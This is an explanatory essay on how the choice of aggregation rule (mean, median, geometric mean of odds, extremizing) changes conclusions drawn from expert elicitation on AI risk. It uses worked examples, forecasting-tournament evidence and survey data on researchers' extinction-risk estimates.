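# How the Choice of Aggregation Rule Changes Conclusions in AI Risk Expert Elicitation

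## From many expert answers to one result

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities, ratings or rankings from experts. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines it as the search for "carefully reasoned judgments" about an uncertain quantity or process, often in the form of probability distributions. The nuclear power industry has long used it, and the European Food Safety Authority has a full protocol for it. AI risk researchers use it to estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction, when AI will reach a given level of ability, which of its harms deserve attention first, and how well companies guard against them.

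Experts seldom give the same answer. An aggregation rule is the formula or procedure that turns their judgments into one number or ranking. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) retells the best-known demonstration of such a rule, which is more than a century old. The statistician Francis Galton asked visitors to an English agricultural fair to guess the weight of an ox, and about 800 people answered. Galton ordered the guesses from lowest to highest and took the middle one, 1,207 pounds. The true weight was 1,198 pounds. If one visitor had written down a million pounds, the middle guess would have moved by at most one place in the order, but the average would have risen by about 1,250 pounds, more than the ox weighed.

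Galton could check guesses about the ox by weighing it, but AI risk estimates often can't be checked against a measurement, and there is very little data to base them on. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 specialists to review other sources of evidence. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, indicate whether a capability exists but are a poor guide to how likely anyone is to use it, or with what consequences. Incident databases suffer from selective reporting, and the common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part in an attack. Researchers therefore use expert judgment to supply the parts of a risk estimate that they cannot measure.

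Expert judgments fill gaps in the data imperfectly, and Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed judgments without some data to calibrate on. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan argues that elicitation should be used only when the best available research will still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision, a condition that much of AI risk meets.

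### Where the combining happens

Aggregation is most obvious across experts, as when five people give five probabilities and a report combines them into one. But a published figure often reflects other aggregation rules as well.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk-modeling method of the organisation SaferAI, which combines estimates both across steps and across experts. It calculates risk as the product of how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, and how much harm follows. Where an attacker must complete every step, the method multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Where any one of several routes is enough, it multiplies the routes' probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from 1. In one variant, a language model plays five cybersecurity specialists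 with different backgrounds, and the method averages their five estimates. The experts look at benchmark tasks ranked by difficulty, and the method produces that ranking by merging three separate rankings with a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by position.

The order of these operations can change the answer. In an example from Dietrich and List, three economists estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each economist's figures multiply correctly, but multiplying the middle estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers gives €2,756 billion, while the middle estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. The averages don't match either, with €3,090 billion against about €3,016 billion. A risk model that multiplies probabilities along a chain has the same problem.

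Answers also get combined across criteria. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which experts answer anonymously in repeated rounds and may revise after seeing the group's answers and reasons. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts spread their probability over levels of severity. Anyone who wants a single ranking from such data must decide how many deaths weigh as much as the systematic suppression of voters. Company scorecards involve the same kind of trade-off, usually expressed as weights on each criterion.

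### The basic rules

Suppose $n$ experts give probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ for the same event. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by their number:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

A linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, $w_1p_1 + \dots + w_np_n$, where the weights add up to 1. The plain mean is the linear pool with equal weights. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Their plain mean is 50%. If the third, whose research is not on polio, gets a weight of one fifth and the others two fifths each, the pool falls to 46%.

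For the trimmed mean, sort the answers from lowest, $p_{(1)}$, to highest, $p_{(n)}$, drop $k$ answers from each end and average the rest:

$$\text{trimmed mean} = \frac{p_{(k+1)} + \dots + p_{(n-k)}}{n - 2k}$$

Trimming until one answer remains gives the median, which is $p_{((n+1)/2)}$ for an odd number of experts. With an even number, the usual convention is to average the middle two answers. Dietrich and List point out that the median minimizes the total distance to the experts' answers, and the mean similarly minimizes the total of squared distances. Squaring gives a far-off answer a large influence on the mean.

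The geometric mean of probabilities multiplies where the arithmetic mean adds:

$$\text{geometric mean of probabilities} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

This rule can give probabilities for opposite outcomes that don't add up to 100%. For the three epidemiologists, it gives 43.8% for eradication and 45.8% for no eradication, a total of about 90%. Elkin and Pettigrew therefore rescale the two numbers to add up to 100%, which raises eradication to about 49%.

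For a yes-or-no event, that rescaled figure is identical to the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, $o = p/(1-p)$, so that 20% becomes 0.25 and 50% becomes 1. The rule converts each answer to odds, takes the $n$-th root of their product, and converts back:

$$o^* = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p^* = \frac{o^*}{1+o^*}$$

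The geometric mean of odds is also called the logarithmic or geometric pool, because it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean of either probabilities or odds zero if the other answers are below 100%. An answer of 100% has no finite odds.

The choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds moves the epidemiologists' result by about one percentage point because their answers are moderate, unlike many answers about AI catastrophes.

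### Two risks and five experts

Suppose five experts estimate risk A at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and risk B at 4%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 10%. In this example, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest answers.

| Rule | Risk A | Risk B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13.2% | 7.0% | A |
| Trimmed mean | 5.3% | 7.0% | B |
| Median | 5.0% | 7.0% | B |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 6.7% | B |
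| Geometric mean of probabilities | 3.0% | 6.7% | B |

On the mean, A is nearly twice as probable as B. On the geometric mean of odds it is about half as probable. No expert has changed an answer. This is a rank reversal: a change in which of two items ranks higher, caused by changing the rule, while the judgments of the two stay the same. (Adding an irrelevant third item can also cause one under some multi-criteria methods.)

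The 50% answer accounts for 10 of the 13.2 points in A's mean. If that answer were 18.9%, A and B would have the same mean, and if it were any lower, B would lead under every rule in the table. The ranking by mean therefore depends on how high this one expert's answer is, while the median stays the same as long as the answer is above 5%. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to very low answers. If the lowest answer for A drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.5% to 2.2%, while the mean stays at 13.2% to one decimal and the median stays at 5%.

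The reversal happens because the experts disagree and their answers are skewed, meaning that they stretch much further in one direction than in the other. If all five experts gave the same number, every rule would return that number. Skew is common with small probabilities, since an expert can go 45 points above a middle answer of 5% but only 5 points below it. B's answers are symmetric around 7%, so their mean and median are equal. The mean and median would still be equal if B's answers spread out to 1%, 3%, 7%, 11% and 13%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop to 5.1%. This is because answers that are symmetric in percentage points are lopsided in odds, as 1% is a seventh of 7% while 13% is less than double it.

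The geometric mean of probabilities can reverse the ranking when only the wording of the question changes. If we ask the same experts for the probability that each harm will *not* happen, pool their answers with the same formula, and subtract the result from 100%, Risk A comes out at 15.8% instead of 3.0%, and B at 7.0%, so A now ranks above B. The other four rules give the same result with either wording. That is a good reason to use the geometric mean of odds wherever a geometric rule seems right.

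Real panels disagree this much, for a mix of reasons. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how AI would change the parts of a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for attackers with little or no AI help, apparently after overlooking that baseline. An outlier can come from a mistake like this or from the only panelist who knows something relevant. An aggregation rule that sees only the numbers can't distinguish the two, so if it gives outliers less weight, it discounts the informed answer along with the mistake.

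### What a reader may want from a panel

Whether 13.2% or 3.5% is the better summary of risk A depends partly on what the summary is for. A reader may want a description of expert opinion, the best available probability of the event, or an input to a decision. These purposes differ, even when the same percentage is used for all of them.

A description is accurate if it correctly reports the experts' answers. "The median was 5%, and answers ranged from 0.1% to 50%" describes the panel on risk A accurately even if the true danger turns out to be far higher. A description can also include more than one number. One option Elkin and Pettigrew examine is keeping the whole set of individual probabilities as the group's opinion.

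If the aim is to find the best probability, the result should be judged by its accuracy, even if the procedure is unfair to some of the panel. In *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, Martini and Sprenger (2015) distinguish an epistemic standard, which is success at tracking the truth, from a social one, which includes whether the procedure took every member's opinion duly into account. In their example, letting one person make the whole decision usually fails the social standard but may meet the epistemic one if that person is by far the most competent. Which pooling rule tracks the truth best depends on how the experts arrived at their answers.

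If a regulator has promised to act on any risk above 10%, only the mean, of all the rules in the table, triggers action on A. Jackson and colleagues note that enforcing a risk threshold may call for cautious, upper-bound estimates, whereas a rough sense of direction may be enough for choosing which safeguards to build first. Sometimes the decision-maker is better off with no pooled number. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests running widely differing expert judgments through the analysis separately to see how each affects the assessment. For A, that would mean checking whether the preferred action is the same at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. But *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on medical statistics, observes that a larger model often needs a single distribution as its input,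 because a separate run for each expert multiplies the scenarios the decision-maker has to read.

Who will use the result also matters. French, Hanea and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement*, distinguish an outside decision-maker who consults experts from a group that must decide for itself. The outsider may reasonably give less weight to experts with a poor record, whereas group members who share responsibility for the decision have a claim to an equal say. In a third situation, which French and colleagues call the textbook problem, experts publish judgments for others to use in circumstances not yet defined, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Most public surveys of AI researchers are of this third kind. Their organisers cannot know whether a reader will take the headline figure as a description of what researchers think or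 as a forecast.

A single project can also combine these purposes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) defines the goal of elicitation as one probability distribution that represents "the current state of expert opinion", which is a descriptive purpose. The same distribution then serves as a best estimate in a network of linked probabilities, which is used to help set the level at which a risk becomes intolerable.

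## What each pooling rule assumes about the experts

Suppose two experts answer the same yes-or-no question, one with 30% and the other with 80%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, applied the usual pooling formulas to this pair and got results from 55% to 100%. Each formula gives the correct probability in some situation, and the situations differ in what the two numbers represent and how the experts arrived at them.

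| Formula | Result for 30% and 80% | Situation in which the result is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 55% | One of two equally likely models is true, and each number is right under one of them |
| Geometric mean of odds | 57% | The experts have separate evidence but overstate it by a factor of two in log-odds |
| Product of the odds | 63% | The experts have separate evidence, and both started from 50% |
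| Larger of the two | 80% | The numbers are chances of two events, one of which contains the other |
| Probabilistic sum | 86% | The numbers are chances of two independent events |
| Sum, capped at 100% | 100% | The numbers are chances of two events that overlap as little as possible |

The 80%, 86% and 100% figures are estimates of the probability that at least one of two events happens. They belong in a risk model when either of two routes would be enough for an attack. If the routes are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2, or 86%. A panel that judges a single event has to choose instead between the mean, the median (which is the same as the mean for two answers), the geometric mean of odds and the product of the odds.

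### Where the rules come from

The mean follows from not knowing which model applies. Tammet and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether a claim is true of "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. The claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and the asker is equally likely to mean either, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55. If one reading is more likely, it gets more weight, and the result is a linear pool. The same calculation works for experts who reason from rival models of the world, provided exactly one of the models is right. Alex Mennen, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, describes this case as a panel in which one member is well informed, nobody can tell which one, and the other members' answers add nothing useful.

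Averaging goes wrong when the experts' evidence adds up. Suppose one has seen only an image and the other only the text that came with it. Both started from 50% and both now say 80%. Two independent findings point the same way, so the right answer is above 80%, but the mean stays at 80%. Bayes' rule gives the correct figure. The odds after seeing evidence equal the odds before, $o_0$, times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An expert who ends at odds $o_1$ must have seen evidence with a ratio of $o_1/o_0$. Ratios from independent evidence multiply, so

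$$o_{\text{combined}} = o_0 \times \frac{o_1}{o_0} \times \frac{o_2}{o_0} = \frac{o_1 o_2}{o_0}$$

If the starting point is 50%, then $o_0 = 1$, and the two answers of 80% give odds of 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 94%.

The combined probability depends heavily on the prior, the probability the experts started from. In Mennen's example, two experts with independent evidence both reach 25%. If they started from 50%, each found evidence against the claim, and the combined answer is 10%. If they started from 10%, each found evidence for it, and the combined answer is 50%. Someone who sees only the two final percentages can't tell which case applies.

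If the two experts had read the same study, multiplying their odds would count it twice. Both would report the same odds $o$, so the product would be $o^2$, and its square root, the geometric mean, would be $o$. This is the usual reason for linking the geometric mean of odds to shared evidence. It is a good argument against multiplying, but it doesn't favor the geometric mean of odds over the plain mean, which also leaves two identical answers unchanged.

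Tammet and colleagues give two situations that do single it out. One involves overconfidence. Write $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ for the log-odds that each expert's separate evidence supports, starting from 50%. The correct total is $\ell_1 + \ell_2$. If both experts report double what they should, averaging the reports repairs the damage exactly:

$$\frac{2\ell_1 + 2\ell_2}{2} = \ell_1 + \ell_2$$

Pooling rules can also combine whole probability curves. Suppose an AI model fails 12 of 20 tasks in one evaluation and 18 of 20 in another. If each evaluator starts with a uniform prior over the failure rate $\theta$, their curves are proportional to $\theta^{12}(1-\theta)^{8}$ and $\theta^{18}(1-\theta)^{2}$. Multiplying the curves gives $\theta^{30}(1-\theta)^{10}$, the result for 30 failures in 40 tasks, which is right if the two sets of tasks had nothing in common. The geometric pool takes the square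 root of this product, $\theta^{15}(1-\theta)^{5}$, as if there had been one evaluation with 15 failures in 20 tasks. It is the cautious choice when nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps.

Real experts usually share some of their evidence, and no fixed formula accounts for that exactly. In one simulation, two experts both saw one shared observation, and each also saw a private one. The best equal weight on each expert's log-odds was 0.6, between the 0.5 used by the geometric mean of odds and the 1 used by the product of odds. That weight still left some error, because the correct adjustment depended on what the experts had observed.

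One justification for the median is that at least half the panel thinks it is not too high and at least half thinks it is not too low. It also depends only on the order of the answers, as Dietrich and List point out, whereas an average depends on the scale. With an odd number of experts, the median of the probabilities and the median of the odds are therefore the same answer. Like the mean, the geometric mean of odds minimizes the total squared distance to the experts' answers, but it measures distance in log-odds. On that scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is nearly three times as long as the step from 40% to 60%.

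The best pooling rule also depends on how forecasts are scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If two experts give 10% and 50%, picking one of them at random scores 0.53 on average if the event happens and 0.13 if it does not. Their mean, 30%, scores 0.49 and 0.09. That is 0.04 better in either case, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement is 25%, which is the result of taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds.

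### Updating, merging and zeros

Suppose that the experts at 10% and 50% are judging an AI risk, and a test result comes out that everyone agrees is three times as probable if the risk is real. If each expert updates first, they move to 25% and 75%, and both rules then give 50%. If we pool first and update the pooled figure, the geometric mean of odds goes from 25% to 50% again, but the mean goes from 30% to 56%. The geometric mean of odds is consistent because a factor common to all the odds passes straight through the root:

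$$\left(\lambda o_1 \times \dots \times \lambda o_n\right)^{1/n} = \lambda \left(o_1 \times \dots \times o_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity.

This counts against the mean only if the experts keep equal weights after evidence that favors one of them. The expert at 50% had more reason to expect the test result than the expert at 10%, so the result is also evidence about whose model is better. Suppose the result had a 60% chance of appearing if the risk is real and a 20% chance otherwise. Then the expert at 50% expected it with probability 40%, and the expert at 10% with probability 24%. Weighting their updated answers in that proportion gives 56%, the same as pooling before updating.

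Unlike the other rules, the linear pool satisfies marginalization, which means that merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterward. In Mennen's example, exactly one of three events A, B and C must occur. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The mean is a third for every event. The geometric mean of odds is 32.5% for every event, so the total is only 97.5%. It also gives 67.5% to "A or B", although A and B separately add up to 65%. The same inconsistencies can arise in a survey that splits AI catastrophe into several kinds. One can rescale the numbers to add up to 100%, but Mennen objects that the figure for A then depends on whether anyone asked about B and C.

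A single 0% forces the geometric mean of odds to zero, so analysts usually replace it with a small number. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, changed answers of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of replacement is arbitrary, but it affects the pooled estimate. If nine experts say 10% and one says 0%, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives a pooled estimate of 6.5%, while replacing it with one in a million gives 3.4%. The arithmetic mean is 9% in either case.

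### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues simulated worlds in which they knew the correct probability, and measured how much worse a bettor would do by using each rule's pooled probability instead. In every round, the bettor divides all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to the pooled probability, at even odds. With 100 units and a pooled probability of 80%, the bettor ends the round with 160 units if the event happens and 40 if it doesn't. The table shows how much slower this money grows than that of a bettor who knows the true probability. The difference is in bits per round, where one bit is a factor of two.

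| How the two reports arise | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Product of the odds | Probabilistic sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings of a question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.310 |
| Independent evidence, start at 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.276 |
| Independent evidence, log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.381 |
| Either of two independent attempts succeeds | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Either of two nested attempts succeeds | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.087 |

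At a loss of 0.089 bits per round, someone who averages where they should multiply has about half as much money as the perfectly informed bettor after ten rounds, and about 1/478 as much after a hundred. Multiplying where averaging is right is worse in one respect, because the bettor's money shrinks over time. Forgetting to correct for a prior of 30% lost the bettor 0.056 bits. Five further worlds dealt with conflicting evidence and overlapping chains of reasoning. Two of them had identical inputs, but the formula that was exact in the one where each objection refuted a particular piece of support lost money in the other, where the objections arose independently.

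The geometric mean of odds is a safe substitute for the mean when the answers are moderate, as in the table, where it loses only 0.002 bits. The loss can be much larger when an answer is extreme. Suppose one model of AI risk implies 0.1%, a rival model implies 50%, and each is equally likely to be true. The correct probability is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 3%, a loss of 0.48 bits by the same formula.

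Many of these errors would not appear in a simple count of right and wrong calls. For two reports, the mean, the geometric mean of odds and the product of the odds always fall on the same side of 50%. They can fall on different sides of other thresholds, and thresholds for acting on a catastrophe are normally far below 50%. In a test where the loss from checking an AI system's answer was a fifth of the loss from releasing a faulty one, the best possible rule had an avoidable loss of 0.165 per round, and the mean had 0.182 when the evidence was independent.

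### Extremizing

If experts hold partly separate evidence, their average is too timid. Extremizing is a rough repair. It multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor $a$ above 1, which amounts to raising the pooled odds to the power $a$:

$$p^* = \frac{o^a}{1 + o^a}$$

A pooled 70% has odds of 2.33. With a factor of 1.5 the odds become 3.56 and the probability 78%.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews literature that gives two reasons for extremizing an averaged forecast: forecasters squeeze their answers toward the middle of the scale, and each knows things the others do not. The right extremizing factor depends on how strong each effect is. For two experts who start from 50%, Tammet and colleagues found that the factor is 1 if they share all their evidence and 2 if they share none. It rises to 4 if they share none and each also reports only half the log-odds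 that the evidence supports. Satopää (2014) criticizes the whole procedure for averaging according to a model that probably misdescribes how people forecast and then applying an ad hoc correction.

Extremizing can also mislead for rare events, because it pushes every answer away from 50% and experts may have started well below that. In the five-expert example, a factor of 1.5 would cut the 3.5% for risk A to 0.7%. Suppose two experts started from 1%, found independent evidence of danger, and both arrived at 5%. The formula for independent evidence raises the estimate to 22%, but extremizing with a factor of 2, which would be correct for a starting point of 50%, wrongly lowers it to 0.3%.

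Extremizing has also failed on ordinary questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), an extremizing factor of about 1.73 worsened the Brier score of pooled AI forecasts from 0.1517 to 0.1542 and raised the squared mismatch between forecasts for a question and for its negation by 61%. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, a factor of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and worsened the logarithmic score, while a factor of 1.5 helped on a later set of questions. By the site's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident on later questions, so a factor fitted to the old record would have overcorrected.

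Some evidence that seems to favor extremizing doesn't show whether it helps. Martin applied a factor of 1.5 to a weighted average of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, and reported an accuracy of 0.985 out of 1, measured by the area under the curve. This measure depends only on whether events that happened got higher forecasts than events that did not. Extremizing doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so it cannot change the score.

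### Which rule has forecast best

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) is the study most often used to argue for the geometric mean of odds. In it, more than 1,300 experts forecast 69 geopolitical events. A geometric mean of odds extremized by a single fitted factor beat several widely used rules. The plain geometric mean of odds did worse than the extremized version but better than the mean and the median.

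Metaculus data point the same way. Over 847 resolved questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the Brier score was 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Without the weighting, the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138. The rules ranked in the same order both times, but weighting recent forecasts more heavily improved the score about twice as much as switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which pooled the first thirty forecasts on each question in a tournament, the median generally beat the mean.

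The geometric mean of odds does less well in tests on AI forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) pooled ten AI forecasts per question and found practically no difference between the mean (0.1140), the trimmed mean (0.1142) and the median (0.1138). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. Peng and colleagues formed 1,121 pairs of AI models and checked how often a pair could match a stronger model. The mean did so for 70 pairs and the geometric mean of odds for 52, though the geometric mean of odds came within 5% slightly more often (375 pairs against 345). Fitting the weights to past data made a much bigger difference, with the linear pool matching the stronger model for 315 pairs and the log-odds pool for 84. However, the linear weights did not have to add up to 1, so the fitting could also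 raise or lower the forecasts overall, which an ordinary weighted mean cannot do.

The geometric mean of odds had its worst result in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven 2026), which asked 15 AI models about 94 questions that were settled only after the models' training data ended. The mean scored 0.313, the median a worse 0.343, and the geometric mean of odds did worse still. All three scored worse than answering 50% every time. The mean of the models' answers was no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones, and for forecasters who know nothing, the best rule is whichever stays closest to 50%. Douven's result therefore shows the risk of pooling overconfident sources more than a general advantage of the mean.

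The rankings probably differ because crowds make different kinds of errors. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) separate the ways pooling can improve a forecast into less bias, less noise and more information. The geometric mean of odds is usually further from 50% than the mean, which helps when a crowd is underconfident and hurts when it is overconfident. On Metaculus, once each rule had its own best extremizing factor, the two had the same Brier score, and the geometric mean of odds did better only on the logarithmic score. Much of its advantage on Metaculus therefore seems to have come from correcting underconfidence.

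### The dispute over extreme answers

Defenders of the geometric mean of odds cite this forecasting record and external Bayesianity. Their most intuitive argument concerns how each rule treats extreme answers. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10%, and an insider with privileged information puts it at 0.1%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 1.0% to 0.3%.

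The geometric mean of odds is also less sensitive than the mean to people who answer 50% because they have no idea. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes an automated version of this, in which a failed AI run counts as a forecast of 50%. If one of five runs fails and the other four give 95%, the failure lowers the mean by about nine percentage points and the geometric mean of odds by about four. For a low-probability risk, an answer of 50% raises the estimate instead. Four answers of 5% and one of 50% have a mean of 14% and a geometric mean of odds of 8.7%.

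Mennen replies that an extreme number need not come from better information. One expert might give every possible sequence of 20 coin flips the same probability, about one in a million, while another gives 10% to one particular sequence. The 10% is less extreme, but it would require remarkable knowledge of the coin. The insider example also assumes that we know who the insider is, and if we do, we should give that person more weight under any rule. Mennen also worries about unreliable sources. Probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, so one bad answer can move the mean of a large panel only slightly, but log-odds have no limits, so one absurdly low answer can pull the geometric mean of odds arbitrarily close to zero.

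Two questions can draw the same ten probabilities but have different right answers, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can get both right. In reply to Mennen, one reader described a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in 10. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket an excellent buy, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. Another reader kept the numbers but changed the question to whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people judge from the sequence's length that this is almost impossible, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Here the mean is much nearer the truth than the geometric mean of odds.

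Mennen also claimed that averaging log-odds is never correct. A third reader produced a simulation that is evidence against this. In the simulation, all the experts follow the same unfolding story, but each stops at a random moment and forecasts from what is known by then. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log-odds gives more weight to extreme forecasts than averaging probabilities does, so it tends to favor the better-informed experts even though nobody can see who stopped when. It beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and by more when the story was more volatile. Mennen accepted that the model gave compelling reasons for the result.

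### Rare events that nobody can score

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions unlike those about AI catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the organizers of the tournament the project won chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, mostly about events less than a year away. The choice of rule hardly matters in that range. In simulated panels of ten whose answers mostly fall within it, the mean and the geometric mean of odds typically differ by no more than 3 percentage points. The difference can reach 18 points when the answers stretch from 0.7% to 99.2%.

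The Brier score also barely penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% is ten times too high, but it worsens the expected score by less than 0.0001. A pooling rule could therefore be badly wrong about rare events and still rank first in a tournament.

Data on outcomes would settle which pooling rule to use, but there are none for AI risk. In the five-expert example, the mean puts risk A at 13.2% and the geometric mean of odds puts it at 3.5%. Over a hundred comparable risks, we would expect about thirteen disasters under the first estimate and three or four under the second, a difference that would be easy to see. Without outcomes, nobody can measure whether AI risk experts are too timid or too bold either, so there is no basis for choosing an extremizing factor from their record.

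Multiplying experts' odds treats their evidence as independent. This is hard to justify for AI risk, because experts who put the same risk at 0.1% and at 50% have probably read many of the same papers. The choice between the mean probability and the geometric mean of odds depends on why the experts disagree. If they hold rival models of how AI will develop, and one of the models is roughly right, the mean probability is the better estimate. If they are interpreting the same evidence with random errors that are roughly symmetric in log-odds, the geometric mean of odds is easier to justify.

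## Surveys of extinction risk: mean, median and share above a threshold

The largest collection of expert answers about AI catastrophe comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran it in 2022 with 738 researchers and in October 2023 with 2,778, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. Their paper on both rounds, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, appeared in October 2025. One question told participants to suppose that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The "extremely bad" outcome received these answers:

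| Statistic | 2022 (559 answers) | 2023 (2,704 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

The mean estimate fell by about a third in little more than a year, but the median stayed at 5%, which was also its value in the first survey, in 2016.

### Why the median did not move

Researchers tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, 58% of them gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so about one in five gave an answer from 5% to just under 10%, and most of those presumably wrote 5%. In order from lowest to highest, these answers run from about the 42nd percentile to the 62nd. The median stays at 5% as long as the middle answer falls within this block.

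In 2022 the median respondent was very near the top of the block of people who answered 5%. If about a dozen of the 559 respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. A constant median of 5% is therefore weak evidence that opinion was stable. A shared median is equally weak evidence that groups agree. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% for this outcome in both industry and academia, among people who studied in Asia and in North America, and among those who had thought more and less about the subject.

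The share above a threshold changes only when answers cross that threshold, and whoever reports the result chooses where to set it. From the 2023 answers, one could report that a majority of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, that over a third see at least a 10% chance, or that one in ten see at least a 25% chance (a figure from the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

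Because respondents tend to give round numbers, it also matters whether a share includes answers exactly at the threshold. The paper sometimes describes its shares as people who gave "at least" 10% and sometimes as those who gave "greater than" 10%. For one question, the share is 51% and the median is 10%. If more than half had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%, so "at least" must be correct.

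A similar check finds a problem elsewhere in the paper. Among researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 71% reportedly gave more than 10% to extremely bad outcomes. The median for that group must therefore be above 10%, but the paper gives a median of 5% for researchers who had thought more. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the two groups differ in a way the paper does not explain.

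### Asking about extinction directly

Each participant also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These are the 2023 results:

| Cause in the question | Answers | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
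| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The means are two to three times the medians because the answers have a long upper tail. On the question about AI advances with no time limit, half the respondents answered 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%, and the upper half contributes the rest. The middle half of the answers spans 19 points, and since no answer can be below zero, at least a quarter of respondents must have answered 19% or more.

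Forecasts of extinction risk often have a mean well above the median. On Metaculus in July 2019, forecasts of human extinction by 2100 from any cause had a median of 1% and a mean of 8%.

The direct questions also give reason to doubt the apparent fall in concern. The 2022 survey included two of them. The mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% for AI advances and from 20.5% to 19.4% for inability to control AI, while both medians stayed the same. Only about 150 people answered each question in 2022, so the comparison could miss small changes. But the standard error of the change for AI advances is about two points, so a five-point drop, like the one in the "extremely bad" question, would probably have shown up. Whether concern appears to have fallen therefore depends on the question as well as the statistic.

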